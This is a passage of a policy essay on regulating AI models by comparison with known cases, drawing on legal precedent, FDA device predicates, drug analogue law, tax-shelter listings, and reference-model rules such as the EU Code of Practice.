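Two further defences of analogy make weaker claims for it. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, argue that lawyers first simply perceive that two cases are alike, and that training and experience shape what they perceive. That may be true of a judge who has seen hundreds of product cases, but an official who has classified only a few AI models has much less experience to draw on. Sherwin (1999), in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, defends analogy for its side effects,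 arguing that it gives judges a large body of data and the work of many colleagues over time, corrects a bias towards discounting earlier decisions, and keeps legal change gradual. Gradual change has both benefits and drawbacks when the technology being regulated changes every few months.

### Small steps

Suppose the regulator decides to regulate E, at (3,4,3), because it is close to A, at (3,5,2). E is slightly worse at hacking than A but slightly easier to get. The next case, (3,3,4), is just as close to E, and the one after that, (3,2,5), is just as close to (3,3,4). If the regulator decides each case by its closeness to the last, it ends up regulating a free chatbot that hacks no better than B, although it regulated A mainly because A was excellent at hacking.

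The same thing can happen on the other side. Starting from B, at (2,2,4), the regulator could leave alone (2,3,3), then (2,4,2), then (2,5,1), which has the highest possible hacking skill. None of these decisions contradicts another, but together they draw a line that depends entirely on whether a model scores 2 or 3 for working time, even though nobody decided that working time should be the test.

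This drift occurs when officials decide open cases by resemblance to the latest decision. The result model alone doesn't cause it, because a regulated precedent settles only cases that are at least as strong. Stating reasons doesn't prevent it, because a regulator who explains that a hacking skill of 4 was enough to regulate A hasn't said that a lower skill would be too little. The regulator would do better to compare every open case with A and B as well as with the most recent decision. Regulators who approve medical devices by comparison with earlier devices have the same problem when the chain of comparisons is long.

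Drift isn't always bad, as *MacPherson* shows. But the judges who made an exception for mislabelled poison in 1852 were not choosing a general duty of care for manufacturers, and might have decided differently if they had known their exception would lead to one.

### Features that no earlier case scored

Cardozo noted that MacPherson's car was designed to go fifty miles an hour, so an unsound wheel made injury almost certain. Speed like that had not come up in the mail coach case. A court can deal with a new feature by distinguishing the old cases, but this is harder in the formal models because they assume that every case has a value on every dimension. Prakken calls this assumption a genuine limitation.

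Suppose officials start to worry about how well copies of a model work together and add this as a fourth dimension, on which A and B were never scored. If the regulator gives both the lowest score, 1, A still covers every model it covered before. A model at (4,5,3,4), for example, is at least as high as A on everything, so it must be regulated. But almost every company that relied on B immediately loses its protection. A model at (2,1,3,4) has the same first three scores as D, which the regulator had to leave alone, but it is now an open case because it scores higher than B on cooperation.

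If the regulator instead treats the missing scores as unknown, neither precedent settles the new case. It could also test A and B now, if they still work. The choice matters because a missing score can mean either that a model lacked an ability or that nobody tested for it. Prakken raises the same ambiguity about trade secrets, where a file that mentions no disclosures may mean that there were none or that there is no information about them.

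### When every new model outscores the old case

AI models keep getting better at hacking and working alone. After a few years, every new model might score at least (3,5,2). All of them would fall under A, and none would be as weak as B. The precedents would still settle every case, but always the same way, so they would no longer distinguish between new models.

Whether this matters depends on why the regulator drew the line, as it does for a compute threshold. If A was dangerous because it could break into a hospital's computers, every model that can do the same is also dangerous, and the regulator should cover them all, even if there are a hundred. But if the regulator picked A because it was the most advanced model of its day, a rule meant for exceptional models now covers ordinary ones.

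New decisions can't fix this. The regulator may still decide open cases as it likes, so it could leave alone a model at (5,4,5), a slightly worse hacker than A. But unless it overrules A, it can't leave alone any model that matches A on every dimension, however ordinary such models have become. If it followed the courts' usual practice, overruling A would change the law for the past too, so companies that had spent years complying because of A would never have been required to.

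## Three fields that already regulate by comparison with known cases

American officials have compared new cases with known ones for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers sell most new medical devices that need its review if they are "substantially equivalent" to an older device. Prosecutors can treat a new drug as illegal if it is "substantially similar" to a banned one. Taxpayers must report a deal to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) if it is "substantially similar" to one the IRS has listed as a tax shelter.

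Resemblance to a known case helps device makers but hurts drug sellers and taxpayers. A device maker looks for likenesses because a product that counts as equivalent can avoid the much harder route of proving from scratch that it is safe. Drug sellers and promoters of tax shelters look for changes that take them outside the comparison.

### How a medical device qualifies

The device route dates from 1976 and is known as 510(k), after a section of the statute. The manufacturer picks an older device, called the predicate, and must notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling the new one. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft guidance, sets out the test, which comes down to four questions:

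1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If not, it isn't equivalent.
2. Does it have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, it is equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If they do, it isn't equivalent.
4. If they don't, do the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate?

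The third question is a form of distinguishing.

A predicate can be a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976, a device that the FDA has moved out of its highest risk class, or a device cleared through 510(k). The FDA did not review the pre-1976 devices before they went on sale. A manufacturer can cite several predicates for a device that combines their features. If a device of low or moderate risk has no suitable predicate, its manufacturer can ask for a "de novo" classification. If the FDA grants it, the device can serve as a predicate for others. The riskiest devices, such as heart valves, generally need premarket approval based on clinical evidence.

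Figures in Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, add up to more than 48,000 clearances through this route between 2008 and 2023, or about 3,000 a year.

### One hip and its 95 ancestors

In 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation to replace it. By then surgeons had implanted ASR hips in about 93,000 people worldwide.

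Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the hip's predicates, and their predicates in turn, back over more than five decades and found 95 different devices. Many predicates in the 510(k) system had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some of them because of poor results.

According to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, Ardaugh and colleagues concluded that the FDA had cleared a device "that was never shown to be safe and effective". The Australian registry of joint replacements showed an unusually high rate of repeat operations after only nine months. Ardaugh and colleagues thought a clinical trial might have revealed the problem.

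The number 95 can mislead because the ancestors form a branching tree. If every device cited two predicates, a device would have 126 ancestors within six generations. The ASR XL's history includes the drift by small steps that any chain of comparisons allows, but also the mixing of features from different predicates. A manufacturer can take the materials from one predicate and the shape from another, so nobody may have tried the combination in a patient.

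The FDA had already asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, to review 510(k). In 2011 its committee concluded that the process could not serve as a check on safety and effectiveness while it relied on equivalence to devices that nobody had checked, and recommended replacing it. The committee also saw no public health crisis from unsafe devices. The FDA kept the route, but in 2016 it required full premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips, so their makers can no longer rely on comparison with an existing device.

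### Recalled devices as comparators

The law bars a device from serving as a predicate if the FDA has taken it off the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. But manufacturers usually recall devices voluntarily, and a device recalled this way can still be a predicate.

Kadakia and colleagues measured the effect in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023). They studied 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44 percent) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Devices whose predicates had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one later (95 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

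Some of this link probably reflects the type of product. A new infusion pump will usually cite an older infusion pump, and if pumps fail often, both will have recalls whichever pump the manufacturer chose as the predicate. Matching reduces this problem but is unlikely to remove it. A regulator can still use a predicate's recalls as a warning sign that is easy to check, because they are public when the application arrives.

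A second study from 2023, which MedTech Dive summarized, found that applicants who cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81 percent more likely than average to have a recall. It also found that devices with older predicates had fewer recalls, which is surprising after the ASR XL. One explanation is that a device sold for twenty years without trouble is a well-tested comparator. In 2018 the FDA considered publishing a list of devices that relied on old predicates, with ten years as the initial cutoff. After public comments, it accepted that an old implant may have a long record of safe use, but that software is better compared with a recent product that has modern protection against hacking.

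*Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?* (2023), an opinion article in a radiology journal, points out that devices cleared by comparison with a bad predicate can stay on the market after the predicate is removed. Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling, a mesh for urinary incontinence, in 1999, but a Johnson & Johnson sling that the FDA had cleared a year earlier by comparison with it stayed on sale, and other companies then cited that sling. Unlike the overruling of a precedent, a recall doesn't apply retroactively to earlier clearances. This protects manufacturers who relied on them but leaves patients exposed to any flaw the later devices share with the recalled one.

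Heavily used predicates can also have very little public evidence behind them. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examines the 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two were on sale before 1976, six had no summary in the FDA's database although the law requires one, and the other three had summaries that mentioned laboratory tests without giving details. The database had no clinical data for any of the 11.

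Devices with full approval are recalled more often than devices cleared by comparison. According to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, 32 percent of devices with premarket approval had a recall within nine years, compared with 12.6 percent of devices cleared through 510(k). For Class I recalls, the most serious kind, the figures were 5.8 and 0.9 percent. The approved devices are riskier to begin with, so this is weak evidence about which kind of review works better. But Class I recalls are rare among 510(k) devices, so even most devices with several times the usual risk will not have one. Comparison seems to work tolerably well for the many products that change little, and the damage comes from the few that changed more than the comparison showed.

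The FDA's main recent reform is the draft guidance of September 2023. It recommends choosing predicates that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods
- have performed safely since they went on sale
- have no unresolved safety problems from their use or design
- have had no recall because of their design

A manufacturer that can't find a better predicate should explain how its device deals with the faults of the one it uses. All of this is advice. The draft leaves the legal test unchanged, so the FDA cannot refuse a legally valid predicate because a better one exists. Two companion drafts covered implants and the use of clinical data. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed all three under the heading "Under Construction". The agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include guidance on AI and surgical robots (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance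 on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### AI tools compared with older tools

The FDA also uses 510(k) for medical AI. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, counts more than 1,200 devices that the agency lists as AI-enabled, and 96 percent of them took this route.

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), Muehlematter and colleagues mapped the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had a predicate without AI. The AI's task also often changed from one generation to the next, especially in radiology. They found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI. That is mildly reassuring, but it is harder to trace a missed tumor to a faulty device than to trace a hip injury to a faulty implant.

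Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, looked more closely at 98 radiology tools that flag, detect or diagnose abnormalities. For 73 of them, which either move urgent scans up the queue or mark suspicious spots, they found no mismatch in function with the original device. The other 25 help with diagnosis, and all descend from two original devices. One is QuantX, for breast lesions, and the other is OsteoDetect, for bone fractures. Several of the steps between generations are large:

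| Predicate | What it looks for | Device cleared by comparison | What it looks for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OsteoDetect | bone fractures | Transpara | breast lesions on mammograms |
| QuantX | breast lesions | Optellum | lung nodules on CT scans |
| Koios DS for Breast | breast lesions on ultrasound | EchoGo Pro | coronary artery disease on ultrasound |
| BoneView | bone fractures | Critical Care | a collapsed lung |

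Transpara then became the most frequently cited predicate for later breast-cancer detectors. All of these steps may satisfy the FDA's definition of equivalence, as Youssef and colleagues accept. The difficulty, as with the snail in the ginger beer, is how broadly to describe the earlier case. OsteoDetect is not comparable to a breast-cancer detector if it is described as "a fracture detector", but it is comparable to nearly everything in radiology if it is described as "software that helps a doctor find and diagnose abnormalities in an image".

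One reasonable defence of these comparisons is that the predicate may serve mainly to settle a device's class and what kind of test its maker should run. A fracture detector and a tumor detector can both be tested by comparing doctors' accuracy with and without the software. On this view, the evidence of safety comes from the new device's own study, and its resemblance to the predicate only shows what that study should measure.

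The defence depends on the quality of those studies, and the public evidence of it is limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices up to 2023. Public documents described a study for 368 of them, and only six of those studies were randomized trials. Manufacturers may submit more than they publish, so outsiders can't tell how much the FDA saw. Kim goes too far in describing 510(k) as having no testing requirements, since the agency reviews performance data when a device's technology differs from that of the device it is compared with.

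Kim's stronger argument is that comparing designs works less well for neural networks than for physical devices. A physical device's form tends to follow its function, so an engineer can learn something about how two devices will behave by comparing their designs. Two neural networks with the same architecture may behave very differently, because their abilities come from the training data. The FDA's risk classes don't correct for this, as they depend mostly on a device's purpose. Kim's example from before AI is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software faults killed patients in the 1980s. It is in the same risk class as a clamp that holds the patient's head still.

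Predicates have become more suitable in one respect. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, studied 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. The predicates had a median age of 2.2 years, and 64.5 percent of the 141 different predicates were AI devices themselves. But only 14 of the 141 were used for more than one new device. Lawyers know what *MacPherson* covers because courts have applied it repeatedly, whereas a predicate cited only once gives the next manufacturer very little guidance.

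Manufacturers still have a strong incentive to find a predicate device. The median review took 151 days under 510(k) and 372 days under the de novo route, and 159 of the 168 devices came through 510(k).

Generative AI fits the scheme less well, since a chatbot that answers medical questions has no obvious predicate and no single task. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA has asked for comments on a "competency-based" approach to such devices. The phrase suggests that reviewers would test what a device can do, much as examiners test doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that could perform a doctor's duties.

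### Designer drugs

The US government bans drugs by listing them in schedules, and in the 1980s chemists got around the lists by altering a molecule slightly. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. The opinion in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which the legal website FindLaw reproduces, quotes its definition. An analogue is a substance that:

- has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two strictest schedules
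- has a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect on the nervous system that is substantially similar or greater
- or, in a particular person's hands, is something that the person claims or intends to have such an effect

In *McFadden* the government accepted that it had to prove the substance was similar in structure and met one of the two conditions on effect. The law treats such a substance as a drug in the strictest schedule if the seller intends people to consume it.

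Deciding whether two chemical structures are similar can be difficult because the answer depends on how they are compared. GHB, a banned sedative, and 1,4-butanediol, an industrial solvent that the body turns into GHB, are both chains of four carbon atoms with an alcohol group at one end. At the other end, GHB has an acid group and the solvent has a second alcohol group. In a drawing, the only difference is one oxygen atom in place of two hydrogen atoms. A chemist comparing drawings will call them very close, while one considering reactions will point out that acids and alcohols behave differently. In *United States v. Roberts* (2004), a federal appeals court allowed a prosecution over the solvent, relying on the drawings and on the fact that the body turns the solvent into GHB.

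In 1992, a federal judge in Colorado had reached the opposite conclusion and dismissed charges over AET, a former antidepressant that prosecutors compared with two banned hallucinogens. The judge found that scientists could not agree on how to measure structural similarity. The government added AET to the banned list the next year, which settled the matter only for that drug.

The disagreement persisted. In its brief in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Supreme Court that appeals courts were using markedly different tests and that no scientific consensus existed. The association had an interest in stressing the confusion, but the cases over AET and the solvent give its claims some support.

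Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine. He sold them under names like "Speed" and "The New Up", often labelled as "not for human consumption" or as free of listed drugs and their analogues. The trial judge told the jury it could convict if McFadden knowingly sold a substance with effects like a banned drug's and meant people to consume it. The jury convicted him on all nine counts.

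The Supreme Court held that this instruction left out part of what the government had to prove. The government must show either that the defendant knew the substance was illegal under the drug laws, even if they didn't know what it was, or that they knew the features that make it an analogue. The Court rejected the argument that the law was too vague, partly because it punishes only people with this knowledge. The Court didn't say how similar two structures have to be.

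A jury's verdict that a substance is an analogue doesn't bind the next jury, because similarity is a question of fact. Thirty years of trials have therefore produced no body of settled cases that a chemist could consult. Chemists can instead consult the list of banned drugs, which officials extend by adding new drugs by name.

### Fentanyl and its relatives

Chemists can alter fentanyl, an extremely strong opioid, in thousands of ways, and banning each version by name was too slow. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned the whole family. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent with the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025.

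The ban defines what it covers by chemical structure. It applies to any molecule, not already listed or approved, that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change. For example, a particular ring may be replaced with another single ring, or certain groups, such as a chlorine atom, may be attached at particular places. Fentanyl is still the exemplar, but the law specifies which differences from it do not matter. A chemist can check a new molecule against the five changes without judging its overall similarity to fentanyl, so two chemists should reach the same answer.

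The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that police encounters with fentanyl-related substances had fallen by about 90 percent in the two years after the temporary ban. Other things changed at the same time, including a similar ban in China in 2019, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the American definition. Deaths from synthetic opioids also kept rising, because traffickers were selling ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal.

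The definition covers too much, because a small change to a drug's structure can make it useless or even turn it into an antidote. Critics of the ban pointed out that government tests had found little or no opioid effect in some covered substances. The definition also misses nitazenes, another family of strong opioids, because their structure is different. Prosecutors can still use the older analogue law against new nitazenes by comparing them with one from the 1950s that was already banned.

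### Tax shelters

The IRS can't check every complicated deal, so it publishes descriptions of arrangements it considers tax avoidance. Anyone who takes part in one of these "listed transactions", or in one substantially similar, must report it. A company that fails to report can be penalized up to $200,000 for each violation, even if the deal turns out to be lawful.

Treasury regulations define similarity more exactly than the drug law does. A deal is substantially similar if the taxpayer expects the same or similar types of tax consequences and the deal is either factually similar or based on the same or a similar tax strategy. The regulations call for a broad reading of this test, in favor of disclosure. Each listing also explains why the IRS thinks the arrangement fails, so a tax adviser knows which features matter.

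Taxpayers must report plans that are substantially similar to ones the IRS has listed, so cosmetic changes to a plan don't remove the duty to report it. Interior Glass Systems, a California company, took part in a plan that let it deduct the cost of life insurance for its owner. The promoters had redesigned the plan after the IRS listed a similar kind in 2007. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the new version was substantially similar to the listed kind and that the company should have reported it.

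The listings were then challenged in court because of how the IRS had made them. The law firm Steptoe describes how Mann Construction challenged the same 2007 notice on life insurance. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before they impose new legal duties, but the IRS had simply issued its notice. A district court accepted the government's argument that Congress had excused the IRS from this requirement, but in March 2022 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit disagreed and struck the notice down. A 2021 Supreme Court decision in a case brought by CIC Services had already allowed challenges to such reporting duties before the IRS enforces them, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Sixth Circuit Sides with Taxpayer in APA Challenge to Reportable Transaction Regime* (2022).

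The IRS had made its other listings in much the same way. The law firm Caplin & Drysdale counted 36 listing notices and six "transactions of interest" notices whose validity was now in doubt. In 2024 another appeals court struck down a notice on tax deductions for conservation easements, which are promises not to develop land. The IRS had already started again with formal regulations for these deals, which it proposed in December 2022 and finished in October 2024. Adding one exemplar with public comment therefore took 22 months.

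None of these rulings faulted the method of comparison, but its results are harder to judge. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office reported that the IRS needed better data on the shelters it was pursuing. Fewer reports of a shelter could mean either that people had stopped using it or that they had stopped reporting it.

### Who picks the known case

| | Medical devices | Designer drugs | Tax deals |
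| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the exemplar | the manufacturer, from tens of thousands | the prosecutor, from the government's list | the IRS |
| What resemblance leads to | permission to sell | criminal liability | a duty to report |
| Who judges it | FDA reviewers, before sale | a jury, after sale | the taxpayer first, then the IRS and the courts |
| How the test handles similarity | same use, no "different questions" of safety | similar structure and effect | similar tax result, and similar facts or strategy |
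| What happens to a bad exemplar | it usually remains available after a voluntary recall | officials can take a drug off the list | the IRS can withdraw a listing, and courts can strike it down |

The biggest weakness of the device route is that the manufacturer chooses the comparison. The reviewer can reject it, but a 510(k) application has no opponent, as a lawsuit does, so nobody has the job of finding a similar earlier device that hurt people. A regulator of AI models could avoid this by choosing the exemplars itself, or by requiring a comparison with the worst relevant case as well as the best.

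The tax test seems the best designed of the three because it specifies which kinds of similarity count. It can also be broad, since a taxpayer who reports unnecessarily loses only some time and fees. The same breadth would be much harder to defend in the drug law, where a wrong guess can mean years in prison. For AI, a loose test would do little harm if developers only had to report models similar to a known dangerous one, but it would do more if similarity alone stopped a release.

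The fentanyl definition is harder to copy for AI. A molecule's structure is fixed, any competent laboratory can determine it, and it gives some indication of the drug's effect. A model's architecture and size are also easy to establish, but they indicate little about what it learned. Nobody could list five changes to a model that leave its dangers intact, because a little more training can add an ability without changing the structure.

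AI systems also change after a regulator has compared them with known cases. DePuy could not have altered a hip implant already in a patient, but a software company can update a device every week, including one that others have cited as a predicate. The FDA lets manufacturers describe future updates in advance and have them approved with the device. Only 28 of the 168 devices Almarie and colleagues studied had such a plan.

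The FDA first asks whether two devices have the same intended use, which also requires each device to have one. A fracture detector does, but a general-purpose model can have thousands of uses. A developer could therefore present any two such models as equivalent by describing their use broadly enough, and a regulator could reject any comparison by describing it narrowly. Tax officials can see the benefit of a deal because the taxpayer must claim it on a return, but the AI abilities that worry regulators are often ones that the developer never intended and may not have found.

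## Named models as reference points for frontier AI

Although general-purpose models are hard to compare, campaigners and governments have been measuring AI models against named ones since 2023. The reference model is sometimes a particular product and sometimes whichever model is strongest at the time.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, now more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

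The letter doesn't define "more powerful" than GPT-4. The phrase could have meant more training compute, better general ability or more skill at something dangerous. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so other laboratories couldn't compare theirs with it. Ability and dangerous skills can be compared only after a model is trained, but the signatories wanted laboratories to stop before training one.

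The name "GPT-4" also covered more than one version, because OpenAI updated the model in June 2023. Epoch AI scores the March version at 126 and the June version at 122 on its Capabilities Index, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. A law using GPT-4 as a reference point would have to name a dated version.

GPT-4 was still a good exemplar for the letter's purpose. Anyone could try it and see what worried the signatories, which a compute threshold would not have shown them. The proposed pause was also only six months, too short for the line to become badly outdated.

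The US government has since regulated two models by name. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that a US company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't screen out foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026).

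The order bound only Anthropic, and the department published no general criteria for other developers to apply to their models. On 26 June another developer, which had shown the government its new models, released them first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could later publish technical parameters to show developers which models concern it. Until then, developers, like Hart's second boy, have to guess what the example covers.

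### The most advanced models

The EU's AI Act refers to the strongest models without naming any. It classifies models as posing systemic risk if they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". "Recorded" could refer to the models of 2024, when legislators adopted the Act, or to today's models.

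The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice took the second view. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they expected only 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, and asked the European Commission to raise it or let companies contest it quickly.

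The Act combines a fixed reference, which covers every model at least as capable as a particular one, with a moving reference, which covers only models near the best available at the time. The compute threshold works much like a fixed reference to GPT-4, the first model known to have exceeded it. The definition of high-impact capabilities, as the chairs read it, is a moving reference.

### GPT-4 and its successors under both designs

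Suppose one law covers every model that scores at least as high on Epoch AI's index as the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and another covers every model within eight points of the current leader. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, so the second law's threshold would have risen from 142 to 158.

| Model | Score | Fixed line (126) | Moving line, August 2025 (142) | Moving line, September 2026 (158) |
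| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126 | covered | not covered | not covered |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, October 2024 | 128 | covered | not covered | not covered |
| GPT-5 nano, August 2025 | 141 | covered | not covered | not covered |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | covered | covered | not covered |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 155 | covered | not yet released | not covered |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 158 | covered | not yet released | just covered |
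| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 166 | covered | not yet released | covered |

The fixed line soon stops distinguishing between models. Within 19 months it covered the smallest model in Anthropic's range, and by August 2025 it also covered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. That model scores 141, although its training used less than a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

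A line that moves with the frontier keeps the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross fixed and moving lines set in training compute. They expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but only 14 to 16 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run at the time, with little change from year to year.

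A moving compute threshold can still miss capable models, just as a fixed one can. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10^24, roughly 1/86 as much, yet scores slightly higher (148 against 147). A threshold set at a tenth of Grok 4's compute would exclude Kimi K2.5.

Developers also find it harder to plan around a moving line, because their status depends on their rivals' releases. And the margin has to be wide enough to allow for measurement error. GPT-5.5 is about 0.2 points above the September line, but the uncertainty range for its score is ten points wide.

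### What the moving line lets go

The top score rose 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a model that leads on the day of its release is more than eight points behind after about six and a half months, so the second law no longer covers it even though its abilities haven't changed. If the leading score keeps rising at least this fast, a new model with Astra's hacking skill could fall outside the law within about half a year.

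By then the skill may also be available in an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, run and modify. Estimates of how far these models trail the leaders depend on what the researchers measured:

- Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or eight points on its index.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a proprietary model had reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.
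- In hacking, the UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).
- An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

An eight-point margin would therefore put the best open-weight model near the line, so that it would sometimes be covered and sometimes not. Release matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, and users can often train away its refusals. Developers of closed models can monitor users, block them or withdraw the model.

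Some AI abilities that recently alarmed people are now cheap. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks. Closed models began to solve parts of it a few months later, and the open-weight Kimi K3 has now done the same, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, at roughly $1,000 each. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

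A moving line exempts the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability if that model is too far behind the leaders. Supporters can reply that once anyone can download a model with that ability, duties on other models that have it protect very little. The newest abilities are also the ones defenders have had no time to prepare for, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. The supporters' argument is strong for an ability that is already freely available, but it doesn't justify exempting the model that first makes it so.

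### One comparison under the Code

The Code's rules on "similarly safe or safer" models ease duties for a new model that is no riskier than one already on the market. Suppose a company sells access to Model R and now wants to sell Model S, a cheaper model. It compares the two separately on each of the four risks the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

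The company first checks whether R qualifies as a "safe reference model", which takes three things:

- R was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the Commission's AI Office has the report.
- The company has "sufficient visibility" into R. The Code assumes this for a company's own models, but for anyone else's the company needs everything required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. This rules out most competitors' closed models.
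- There are "no other reasonable grounds to believe" that R's risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares S with R, and three conditions must hold. First, the company must foresee no "materially different" way for S to cause the harm. Second, S's scores on up-to-date "light-weight benchmarks" of general ability and of the risky skill must be "all lower than or equal to" R's, within a negligible margin of error. Third, the company must know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The second condition resembles the result model of precedent, with test scores as the dimensions.

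Suppose S scores no higher than R on everything except hacking, where it scores seven points higher. S is then similarly safe for three risks but not for cyberattacks. The company can skip outside testing for those three, and it doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to study them after release. It still has to seek outside testers for hacking. If S is among its most capable models, the company must also keep sending the AI Office an updated report every six months, because the exemption from those reports requires S to be similarly safe for every risk.

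The company explains the comparison in its report, which normally reaches the AI Office by the day S goes on sale. Unlike an FDA reviewer, the office doesn't have to approve the comparison first.

If the company later published S's parameters, users could remove its safeguards, which they can't do with R. S would probably lose its status for every risk that those safeguards reduce.

The Code handles a reference that turns out to be unsafe better than the FDA's device route does. If criminals used R in a major attack and R lost its status, the company that had relied on it for S would have six months to find another reference or do the work it had skipped. When a device is recalled, later devices cleared by comparison with it keep their clearance. But six months is also about how long a leading model stays within eight points of the top.

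Other features look more like the device route. The company chooses the reference. Models sold before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, as devices from before 1976 can, although this matters less each year because the new model must not be more capable than its reference. The Code also lets companies disregard "minor increases" in ability that don't materially raise the risk. These increases could add up if S became the reference for the next model. The Code's wording suggests that a model that skipped parts of the full assessment hasn't completed it and so can't be a reference, but the Code doesn't state this outright.

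### Alike on most tests

Two models can score alike on short tests and differ on longer ones. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. On the long attack, V4-Pro fell behind even Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, while Opus 4.5 got further. If V4-Pro had been the reference model and the short tasks the only benchmark, Opus 4.5 could have passed as similarly safe. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it plans poorly over long tasks.

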